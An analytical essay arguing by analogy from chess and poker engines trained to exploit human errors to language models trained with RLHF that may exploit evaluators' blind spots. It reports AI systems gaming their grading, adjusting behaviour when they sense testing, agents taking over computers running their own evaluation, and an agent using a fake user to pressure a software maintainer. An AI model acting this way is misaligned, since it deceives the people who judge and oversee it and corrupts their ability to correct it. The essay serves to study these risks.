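# Exploiting human game opponents as an analogy for optimizing against human evaluators

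## The argument and how both kinds of system are trained

Developers of a game-playing program can aim for sound play against any opponent or for wins against people. These aims differ because people repeat certain mistakes, and a program that steers towards positions where people go wrong may beat them more often than one that always picks the objectively best move. Exploitation means gaining more from another player's predictable mistakes than sound play would. Engines for odds chess, in which one side starts without one or more pieces, rely heavily on exploitation when they play the side with fewer pieces, because that side would normally lose to correct play.

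Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn from people. Their developers collect judgements from evaluators, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users whose reactions the company records, and train the model to give answers that people are likely to prefer. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators make their own recurring errors. They may mistake a confident tone for knowledge, or miss a type of bug that they never test for. A blind spot is an error that an evaluator makes repeatedly and in the same direction, so that a system can learn it.

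An argument by analogy connects the two cases.

1. People err predictably. Human players and human evaluators both make some mistakes that recur and lean the same way.
2. Training a program for wins against people rewards moves that make use of those mistakes, because such moves win more often.
3. Training a language model for approval has the same form. The system tries something, a person or a learned substitute for a person affects the score, and training makes whatever scored well more likely.
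4. Training for approval may therefore reward answers that make use of evaluators' mistakes.

It matters that the mistakes are predictable, because scattered mistakes mostly cancel out over a large set of judgements. An image classifier can learn to read handwritten digits from labels that are mostly wrong, as long as the right label is the most common one. Similarly, training has little error to exploit when as many evaluators overrate an answer as underrate it, but when most of them overrate it, the extra score is indistinguishable in the data from a reward for quality.

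The comparison in step 3 is the easiest part of the argument to challenge. A chess opponent resists, and the rules decide who won, whereas an evaluator wants the answer to be good and also judges it. Step 4 is qualified with "may" because a predictable mistake isn't always worth exploiting, for instance when a correct answer would score just as well.

One could reach step 4 without mentioning games, since strong optimization of any flawed measure tends to find the flaws. But games let researchers measure exploitation fairly directly, because a strong chess engine can identify a human move as a mistake and estimate how much it hurt the player's chances. Nobody has an equivalent for an essay or career advice. Games are therefore an attractive source of evidence, but that evidence transfers only as far as the parts of the two training processes match. No known work compares the two processes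 part by part. Writers on AI risk have argued for years that evaluators' systematic errors will shape the systems that learn from them, and game researchers have measured the gains from exploiting an opponent's weaknesses, but the full argument has no standard published statement.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports on the Hinton Lectures that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, gave in Toronto in November 2026. It says that AI systems are learning to game the process by which people grade them. The introduction to the published transcript, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), says that current training produces models that "want high scores", and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. Two cases from the lectures, however, do not involve evaluators' blind spots. In one, agents took over the computers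 running their own evaluation, which is an attack on the test system. In the other, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude used a fake user to pressure the maintainer of a software project. The agent misled a person, but that person was an obstacle to its task and had no part in scoring the model.

### A weak and a strong conclusion

Step 4 leaves open what exactly training would produce, and two quite different claims tend to travel under the same words.

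The weak conclusion is that a model's outputs come to fit its evaluators' errors, as training shifts its answers towards whatever they overrate. This can happen without the model representing the evaluators or the fact that they are mistaken. The strong conclusion is that the model also comes to represent those errors. Its internal computation includes a prediction of where people will go wrong, and that prediction helps determine the output.

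The difference between the weak and strong conclusions shows when the evaluator changes. Suppose the annotators who rate code never try unusual inputs, and training has produced a model whose code works on ordinary inputs and fails on the rest. If only the weak conclusion holds, an expert who does try unusual inputs will get the same faulty code and mark it down. A system that fits the strong conclusion could write careful code for the expert and careless code for everyone else. Better annotators ought to correct the first model, at least on the errors they now catch, but the second might just exploit whatever they still miss.

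Evidence for the weak conclusion is therefore not yet evidence for the strong one. The two are easy to confuse because phrases like "learning to game the grading" suggest a system that takes its graders into account. Christiano's lectures do contain a claim of the stronger kind. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said systems can become aware that someone is testing them, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. If that is right, some models do hold information about their evaluators. It would still take separate evidence to show that this information covers evaluators' mistakes and that it came from training for approval.

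### Equilibrium play and best response

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to show the game side of the analogy in full. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a player who chooses uniformly at random averages 0 per game against any opponent, because each of the opponent's moves is equally likely to win, draw or lose. This is equilibrium play, which in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss means a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

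Suppose instead that an opponent plays rock in 40% of games, paper in 30% and scissors in 30%. Uniform random play still earns 0 against this opponent. Always playing paper wins against rock and loses to scissors, so it earns 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 per game. Always playing rock would earn 0, and always playing scissors would lose 0.10. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against a particular way of playing, including its mistakes.

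The best response is much more extreme than the mistake it exploits. The opponent leans towards rock by a few percentage points, and the most profitable reply is to play paper every time. This reply is fragile, because if the opponent switches to scissors, it loses 1 per game, while playing uniformly at random still earns 0 on average. Risking 1.00 to gain 0.10 is worthwhile only if the chance that the opponent has switched is below one in eleven. A player can compromise by choosing paper in half the games and playing at random in the other half, which earns an average of 0.05 per game against the original opponent and loses at most 0.50.

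*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) measures this vulnerability by a strategy's exploitability, which is how much more the best reply can earn against it than the replying player would get at equilibrium. Uniform random play has an exploitability of 0. The player who favors rock scores 0.10, and the player who always plays paper to exploit that habit scores 1.00, ten times as high.

Their own experiment used Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, small enough for a computer to calculate equilibrium play and exact best responses. They trained a network to detect an opponent's habits and shift away from equilibrium play accordingly. Against twelve flawed opponents, the network earned an average of 0.106 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per hand more than equilibrium play did on the same deals. Most of that gain came from opponents that made large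 errors, such as one that raised wildly, against which the gain was 0.821. Against an opponent that called a little too often, the network did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play. The opponents were artificial, made by distorting the equilibrium strategy in a chosen direction, so these figures don't measure how exploitable people are. They do show that trying to exploit an opponent's weakness can earn less than equilibrium play.

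Many of the strongest game programs learn by self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and training makes it more likely to repeat the moves that won. Since the copies improve along with the program, a trick that works only on weak opponents soon stops winning, and training favours moves that work against strong opponents.

A program must encounter human mistakes during training to learn to exploit them. Live opponents are far too slow for the number of games needed, so developers can instead use a human stand-in, a model trained to imitate people. In chess, this is a network trained on records of human games to choose the moves that people choose. If the stand-in stays fixed and keeps making human mistakes, training pushes the program towards a best response to it, as paper is to an opponent who always plays rock.

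This arithmetic requires no theory of the opponent. "Always play paper" exploits the rock-lover as fully as any strategy can, yet it contains no information about the rock-lover. This is the clearest example of the weak conclusion. Caen and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately built a model of the opponent into their poker network, where one of the two output components serves only to predict the opponent's next action. RLHF does not require the system in training to make any such prediction, and whether it learns to do so anyway depends on what training does inside the network.

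### From human judgements to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model trained to predict text on a large amount of human writing, and usually on examples of good answers too. The model can answer questions, but the quality of its answers varies a lot. Developers have no formula for answer quality that they could optimize directly, so they ask people to judge the answers.

An annotator sees a prompt, such as a request to explain a medical term, and two answers from the model, then marks the better one. Developers prefer this kind of comparison to scores out of ten partly because annotators use such scales differently, while most can say which of two answers they like more. The result is a large table of prompts, pairs of answers and choices.

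The next step turns that table into a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It is the human stand-in of RLHF. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the formula says that

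$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. A wins 50% of comparisons if the scores are equal, about 73% if it leads by one point, and about 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula allows for human error only as chance variation around the true difference in score. A blind spot is systematic, so it ends up in the score itself. Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally accurate answers and pick the one with the more confident tone 60% of the time. The scores that best fit those choices differ by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. The reward model then gives confident answers an extra 0.41 points, which correctly predicts the annotators' choices.

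The next step is optimization. The system in training, seen as a rule for choosing answers, is called the policy. It answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats many times. The annotators take no part in the loop, although developers may later ask them for new comparisons. The reward model can still give a high score to an answer that no annotator would have approved of.

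To limit the damage, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\text{start}}$. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

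The KL penalty is largest for increases in behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. If the starting model opens 20% of its answers with flattery and the policy raises this to 60%, the KL from that change alone is about 0.38. If the starting model offers the reader a bribe once in a million answers and the policy raises that to 60%, the KL is about 7.6, twenty times as much. The penalty is therefore a decent obstacle to bizarre ways of winning approval, but a poor one to ordinary ways such as flattery and false assurance, because text written by people is full of them.

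In the short textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the reward model's score a proxy objective that at best correlates with how useful the model is in practice. Pushing too hard on the score leads to over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality first improves and then falls. A stronger KL penalty reduces the problem at any given distance from the starting model, but may slow training. Lambert thinks RLHF can never fully eliminate over-optimization, because the reward is itself a learned model.

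Two of Lambert's examples look alike on a training chart but have quite different implications for the argument. Some models learn to give long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, while others learn to repeat rare words that raise the score through a quirk of the reward model. No evaluator likes repeated rare words, so that failure exploits only the reward model. Long, confident answers could well exploit the evaluators, since people plausibly overrate them. But Lambert treats the question of which errors in the process cause such failures as open, and a model that becomes wordy under RLHF does not by itself prove that its annotators overrated wordy answers.

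The comparison with human opponents applies only to training in which a person's judgement, or a prediction of it, sets the score. After a model's first training, developers now also train it on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as sums or code that must pass tests. A model may find flaws in the checking program, but this doesn't involve a human evaluator's blind spots.

### The matching parts

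| Part | Game program trained to beat people | Language model trained with RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human | An opponent, who may choose a bad move | An evaluator, who may prefer a bad answer |
| Stand-in | A network that imitates human moves | A reward model that predicts human preferences |
| Score | The result of the game | The reward model's number, less the KL penalty |
| Optimizer | Reinforcement learning over many games | Reinforcement learning over many answers |
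| What counts as success | A win under the rules | Approval in training; a good answer, for the developers |

The two stand-ins have different roles. The chess stand-in makes moves, and its mistakes change the position on the board, but it doesn't determine who wins. The reward model only determines the score. The chess program can therefore profit from the stand-in's false belief only when that belief leads to a bad move, whereas a model trained with RLHF profits directly from an error in the reward model. This difference also explains why success in the last row has one meaning for chess but two for RLHF, winning approval and giving a good answer. A win over a blundering opponent is still a win, but a mistaken evaluator can approve a bad answer.

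The KL penalty has a counterpart in the poker experiment, though not in every game program. Caen and colleagues trained their network on a mixture of equilibrium play and the best response to the current opponent, giving equilibrium play more weight the less exploitable that opponent was. They decided against an RLHF-style KL penalty, reasoning that it would penalize any departure from equilibrium play and so suppress the ones they wanted the network to learn. This gives some reason to expect the RLHF penalty to restrain exploitation too. But their network stayed close to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, whereas an RLHF policy stays close to a model that has learned to continue human text. That model has no comparable guarantee, and its answers may already contain errors that evaluators miss.

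## Chess engines trained to beat people from a losing start

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that volunteers built after the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself in 2017. Since November 2023, some of these volunteers have run versions of Leela on the chess website Lichess that give odds, which means the engine starts without a knight, a rook, a queen or some combination of pieces. Anyone on the site can challenge them. These odds bots are the clearest case of an engine tuned to human weakness. By 6 December 2025 they had played 1,002,197 games, including 697,911 in which the engine started without its queen, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

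### Why ordinary engines do badly without a queen

With equal pieces, no human has a realistic chance against Stockfish, which most people consider the strongest chess engine. A queen down, it loses to amateurs. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes playing ten such games against Stockfish 14 at full strength and losing only one. titotal's strength was roughly 1100 on the rating scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, where masters start at about 2200. (Chess ratings follow the Elo system, in which a lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 75%.)

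titotal's method was to avoid gross blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three, the human starts with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. After both sides have traded all their bishops and knights, it is 27 against 18, or 50% more, and the engine has few pieces left to set traps with. The handicap had to be large for this to work. At rook odds, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw, and needed about 30 more to get a win.

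An ordinary engine compares moves by what happens after the opponent's best replies. This is a sensible precaution when the pieces are equal. But when the engine is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so the comparison does little to identify the move with the best practical chance. Even if nine out of ten amateurs would fall into a trap, the search values it as though the opponent will avoid it. The engine may also accept an exchange of knights because the position is lost either way, even though the exchange removes a piece that could have caused the opponent trouble.

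Some of this is bad odds play against any opponent. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the Leela bots, argues that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges against anyone, because having 8 points against 9 is better than having 4 against 5. In the discussion thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), he also reports that the odds bots do far better than normal engines when giving odds to bots trained on human games, and he expects a smaller but still clear advantage against traditional engines. So part of the project's gain is better play from behind against any fallible opponent. No known experiment separates that part from the gain due to specifically human mistakes.

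### Contempt settings

The developers' first remedy was contempt, a setting that makes an engine evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker. Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced a version of contempt that adjusts those three numbers for the rating difference between the players. The suggested difference for knight odds was 250 points. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) reports that the developers had raised it to 500 by the time the first bot went online, with Leela set at 3300 and the human at 2800.

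Contempt uses only the opponent's rating and no information about which mistakes people make. It also leaves the network's suggestions of promising moves unchanged, so it works as intended only after a fairly long search, of at least 10,000 positions.

This was already enough to make the engine strong against people when it started without one of its knights, a handicap called knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, estimates the bot's strength at knight odds at about 2630 on the FIDE scale in rapid games and 2700 in blitz, with only a few minutes per player. In bullet games, with one minute per player plus one second per move, it won 178 games, drew 2 and lost none against opponents with an average rating of 2560.

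At queen odds, contempt worked much less well. The bot performed at only about 1800 in rapid games on Lichess, whose ratings run higher than FIDE's at this level. The standard network had learned from ordinary chess, and its play got worse as more pieces were missing. When the engine started without a bishop, the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishop were still there, and overlooked the pawn weaknesses that its absence caused. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports this failure and that the best contempt settings hardly differed across handicaps. The developers concluded that the setting mainly led the engine to play reasonable openings and avoid forced exchanges.

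### Networks that imitate human players

To go further, the developers needed a supply of opponents that make human mistakes. Weakening a strong engine doesn't produce them. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far ahead Stockfish could look and checked how often it chose the move a human had played. Every version they tested matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak players. Limiting the search made Stockfish worse at chess without making its errors resemble those of weaker human players.

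Maia is a set of nine networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games by players in one rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Its design came from AlphaZero, but it was trained to predict the move the person played, good or bad. Each network did best on players near its own band, with reported peak accuracies between about 51% and 53%, compared with 46% for the best Leela version and 41% for the best Stockfish version. Maia also beat Leela at predicting moves that were large errors, which matter most for exploitation.

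Two people of equal rating often choose different moves in the same position, so no single prediction can always be right, and an accuracy of about 50% is better than it may look. The network also gives a probability for every legal move. A training opponent that draws its moves from those probabilities can make a typical mistake about as often as people do, even if it can't predict when a particular person will make it.

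Maia chooses its moves without looking ahead. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding even ten steps of search made it 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting human moves, because search shifted its choices towards better moves than people make.

Later versions of Maia predict human moves more accurately. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings into account, because people play differently against stronger and weaker opponents. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which also uses both ratings. On the same test positions, Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original.

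Imitation without search works less well for the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combined Maia-3 with Stockfish's evaluations of Maia-3's candidate moves. This raised move-prediction accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% on blitz games by people with Lichess ratings above 3000, but brought almost no improvement for those rated between 2500 and 2800. Elite players evidently reject some natural-looking moves after calculating. A model that stands in for them without calculating will therefore fall for some traps they would avoid.

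### Training against the imitations

In 2024 the developers began to fine-tune Leela's networks for odds play by training existing networks further on new games. In these games, a Leela network that started down a piece or more played a human-like network with all its pieces. Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* lists the early opponents as Maia 1900, Maia 2200, Elite 1 and Elite 2, and members of the group later added their own. Training a new odds network took only 100,000 to 500,000 games because it started from a strong network. Kaufman estimates that training from scratch would have required millions.

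Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the games, explains in the same thread that White is always the engine giving odds and Black is always the imitation of a person. The network therefore learns to suggest White moves that work at a handicap and Black moves that a person would probably play. A search that uses this network can look for White moves whose correct reply people are likely to miss.

The network's evaluations also change, because an AlphaZero-style network learns to value positions from the results of games, and in these games Black erred in human ways. A position that is lost against perfect play but hard for people to handle can therefore get a fairly good evaluation. According to Leela Chess Zero, the engine with the new networks no longer needed contempt to account for such difficulties and found reasonable moves after searching fewer positions. The networks had learned only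 White's side of odds play, so to play a handicap game as Black, the engine has to swap the colours before the network evaluates the position.

A Leela odds network, unlike the rule of always playing paper, contains information about its opponent, because its developers put human-like moves into the training data and had the same network learn both sides. The poker network of Caen and colleagues is similar in this respect. Neither case shows that a system would learn to predict people without such a design.

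The human-like networks draw on the games of very many players, so an odds network trained against them models the average player and has no information about its current opponent's habits. This affects how the bots handle draws. The Leela Chess Zero project explains that the engine evaluates its chances as if the opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap. It therefore often allows a draw by repetition when the opening goes badly, even though it would probably do better to play on against a weaker player.

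Human weakness also shapes the bots outside their training games. Kaufman decides which new networks and search changes to adopt mainly by testing them against networks that imitate human play. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Naphth, 2025) reports that, for a match in January 2025, the knight-odds bot used an opening book that Kaufman had based partly on how lines had performed against human players.

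### Search-contempt

The new networks still had a problem, which came from the search. Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that isn't in it yet. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. At each position along the way, a rule called PUCT picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

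$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

$Q_a$ is the move's average evaluation from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. $P_a$ is the probability the network gave the move before the search, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has visited the move, $n$ is the total number of visits for all moves in the position, and $c$ is a constant. At first the second term dominates, so the search mostly follows the network's suggestions. As visits accumulate, that term shrinks for moves the search has already tried often, and the choice depends increasingly on $Q_a$.

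On the opponent's turns, an odds network predicts human moves, so a short search simulates an opponent who makes human mistakes. A longer search gradually shifts toward the best replies, which makes the simulated opponent stronger until it avoids every trap and the engine plays much like an ordinary one again. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that the developers had to limit the search to about 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds, because the bots played worse when they searched more.

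Joshi's solution always uses PUCT to search the engine's own turns. On the opponent's turns, it uses PUCT only until the position has received a fixed number of visits, called $N_{scl}$. It then freezes the proportions in which it has visited the opponent's moves and picks moves at random in those proportions, no matter how good or bad they turn out to be. This lets the engine look deeper for itself while the simulated opponent stays as weak as before.

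Suppose the engine is considering a trap, and the opponent has two plausible replies. Taking a piece is natural but a mistake, and gives the engine an expected score of 0.80, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Retreating is correct and leaves the engine with 0.10. The engine could instead play a quiet move worth 0.20 whatever the opponent does. If the first ten visits include six captures and four retreats, the trap is worth 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.52, so the engine should choose it. But an ordinary search finds that retreating is better for the opponent and directs its further visits there. After 60 visits, only six of them captures, the trap's average has fallen to 0.17, below the value of the quiet move. Search-contempt keeps the proportions at 60% captures and 40% retreats, so the trap stays at about 0.52. This is the correct value against people if they take the piece 60%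 of the time.

Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The figures are the percentage of games that the engine won.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

Ordinary search improved with the first increase but lost most of that gain with the second, while search-contempt improved both times. Even at 800 positions, the best setting for ordinary search in the table, search-contempt won far more often with about the same computation. The table covers only one opponent, so it can't show how either method would do against people. Joshi reports that the bots gained about 150 Elo points against people online after adopting the new search. A gain of that size would raise the engine's expected score against a previously even opponent from 50% to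 about 70%.

Search-contempt is not inherently tied to human play. The frozen proportions come from a short search with whatever network the engine uses. With an odds network they partly reflect human habits, but with a standard network they reflect the errors Leela makes in a short search. Joshi gives an example from a game that a standard network played against itself with $N_{scl}$ set to five. A quiet rook move would have kept the game level, but the search favored a pawn advance because the network evaluated the resulting position as even, at 0.004 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The true value was about −0.82, so an opponent who looked a little further would have been winning.

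Exploitation carries the same risk here as in the smaller games, but the developers have since reduced it by splitting the search. Mcgowan writes in the thread Kaufman started that part of the visits now goes to ordinary search, to prevent most of the blunders that a very low $N_{scl}$ causes. The rest goes to sampling from the frozen proportions, and this part grows as the search continues. The problem is only partly solved, because a long enough search still finds the refutations of the engine's tricks, and the engine then stops trying them.

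### Results against people

The odds networks were already beating grandmasters before search-contempt existed. In 2024, Leela's knight-odds bot played 18 unofficial games against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus ten seconds per move, and won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares this with the best earlier result at that handicap and time limit, by the engine Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters. Leela scored 83% and Komodo Dragon 33%. The opponents differed, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the new training, but it is probably too large for the choice of opponents to explain fully.

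After the bots adopted search-contempt in February 2025, much stronger players lost to them. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a knight-odds blitz match 14 to 2 and a rook-odds match 9.5 to 4.5, but drew a queen-odds bullet match. Between February and December 2025, the rook-odds bot scored about 75% in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

| Handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's result |
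|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds per move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 14 points to 2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second | 14 points to 20 |

In a public challenge in March 2026, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. The engine started without its queen and the human without one knight. At the original time limit of about three minutes per player, the engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly against international masters, the title below grandmaster. Kaufman then added one second per move.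 Several days later, Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize after losing more games than he won on the first day. The next best score at that time limit was 25 to 32. A second challenge, at odds of two knights, opened on 21 March.

Opponents in these challenges had almost no time to think. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), a discussion of the first challenge, a chess programmer objected that blitz proves nothing because people overlook simple things at that speed anyway. This is a fair objection to using the results to measure human chess ability, and the bots do perform considerably worse in slow games. The results are better evidence of exploitation, because Stockfish's opponent also blundered but lost only one game in ten.

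Kaufman writes in that thread that people lose some games through tactical blunders and others through many small errors. The two are hard to separate because a player may blunder only after using up most of their time in a difficult position. At full queen odds, the human usually has to make at least one fairly obvious blunder to lose. In the queen-for-knight games, the engine often kept the position closed, so the human could not find a way to make progress without giving back material. Many players then failed to win endgames in which they were still a piece ahead. Those who did beat the bot needed more than 70 moves on average.

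## Training against an imitation of the human

A Leela odds network needs at least 100,000 training games. At ten minutes a game, these would take one human opponent almost two years of nonstop play. Evaluators of language models are also slow, and they must be paid. Developers in both fields therefore train mostly against a stand-in for the human. Researchers do the same for cooperative games. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) tracks its agents' progress by pairing them with a network cloned from human play.

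This changes the question. Training can show that a system exploits its stand-in, but it exploits people only if they have the same weaknesses.

A stand-in copies some of its errors from the people it imitates. It also makes errors of its own, because its data are limited or because it meets situations the data don't cover. An engine that learns to invite a natural-looking capture has learned a trap if people fall for it too, but a bad move if only the stand-in does. Maia, for example, tends to fall for traps that elite players avoid by calculating. People also have weaknesses that the stand-in lacks. A network never gets tired, so an engine can't learn from it how to wear an opponent down.

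### An adversary trained on imitated choices

Training a system against the stand-in and then testing it on new people is the direct way to separate the errors the stand-in shares with people from its own. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this for three simple psychology tasks in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. For each task, they trained a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past events from one step to the next, to predict people's choices. They then froze that network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one, the adversary, to steer its choices. They tested the adversary on people recruited online. They considered training it on live people unfeasible because of the delays and the number of samples required.

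In the two-option task, a person repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make the person choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it could not simply give the target more rewards.

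The imitation had learned from 484 people. The adversary drew 76.4% of the imitation's choices to the target, and 70% of choices when it faced 157 new people. An even split would be 50%, so about three quarters of the effect above that level carried over to people.

In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target square early on, until the imitation had settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to moments when the imitation was unlikely to choose that square, so most went uncollected. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once and go straight back, so the adversary put a reward on it just after they had tried it without success.

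Dezfouli and colleagues also ran the procedure on Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, in place of people. The adversary led a network that imitated the algorithm to choose the target option 73.8% of the time, and the algorithm itself 73.4% of the time. An adversary trained against a good imitation can therefore work almost as well against the original. The researchers suggest that the larger drop with people may be due to differences between the participants who supplied the training data and those who took the test.

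They then swapped the adversaries. The one trained for people got the imitation of Q-learning to choose the target option only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained for Q-learning got the imitation of people to choose it 58.1% of the time. Most of the effect depended on how the particular learner made its choices, so an adversary trained on the wrong kind of learner would probably have had little influence on people.

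The response-inhibition task had 350 trials. People had to press a key for a common symbol, which appeared in 90% of trials, and hold back for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. It received no information about the current person's responses, so it had to rely on how people generally behave. After training on an imitation of 770 people, it caused 139 new people to make an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. It placed more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people's attention had slipped, but spread them out, since bunching them would probably have made people alert again. The analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so it covers fairly attentive participants.

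The social-exchange task was a ten-round game between an investor and a trustee. In each round, the investor received 20 units of money and could give any part of it to the trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount given, and the trustee decided how much to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. The imitation investor was modeled on the play of 232 people who had faced a trustee that made random repayments.

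Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It returned a lot in the early rounds, which led people to invest more, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. They trained a second adversary to equalize the two players' total earnings and tested it on 155 people. It left a smaller gap in earnings than either the random trustee or the profit-seeking adversary. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than with the imitation. The same method can steer people towards fair or unfair outcomes, depending on what the designers reward.

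People varied widely around these averages. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed adversaries of this kind in the two-option and response-inhibition tasks and classed 36% of participants as resistant. A measure of each person's ordinary behaviour predicted their susceptibility fairly well, with an absolute correlation of 0.60.

An adversary may also push the imitation into situations that its training data do not cover, where it predicts people's behavior poorly. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan tried to limit this by using very small imitations, with ten units for the two-option task, eight for response inhibition and three for social exchange (*Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*). They also propose retraining the imitation on people's responses to the adversary and repeating the process.

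The two-option task is closer to RLHF than chess is, because the adversary earned its reward directly from the person's choice. However, the researchers set out to steer people and gave the adversary the imitation's running summary of each person's history. RLHF developers want good answers, so any steering of evaluators would be a side effect.

### Three rewards

With a language model, a third quantity matters besides the stand-in's score and the person's opinion, namely whether the answer is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards:

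- Correctness, $R^*$, is what the developers really want. Experts without a time limit can establish it, but they cost too much for large-scale training.
- Human judgement, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of an ordinary evaluator with limited time, who may miss subtle errors or trust an assertive tone.
- The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic substitute for that verdict, usually a reward model's prediction of it.

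If all three are on the same scale, the total error in the training reward splits into two parts:

$$R^{\text{train}} - R^* = (R^{\text{human}} - R^*) + (R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}})$$

The first bracket is the evaluators' error and the second is the reward model's. Suppose an answer is wrong, so $R^* = 0$, but 60% of evaluators would accept it and the reward model predicts that 90% would. The evaluators' error is then 0.6 and the reward model's is 0.3. Now suppose the answer is a page of nonsense that no evaluator would accept, but the reward model still predicts that 90% would. The evaluators' error is then 0 and the reward model's is 0.9. The reward is 0.9 in both cases, so training encourages both answers equally.

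A policy can exploit the reward model without fooling people. Wen and colleagues point out that the policy never observes human judgement during training, so a trick that raises the training reward works on people only if it generalizes to them. They also consider tricks that exploit only the reward model less harmful, because people can recognize the bad output and reject it.

A more faithful reward model is therefore only a partial remedy. It reduces the errors in imitating the evaluators, but not the evaluators' own errors. A perfect imitation of fallible evaluators would overrate everything they overrate, and every exploit a policy found in it would also work on them.

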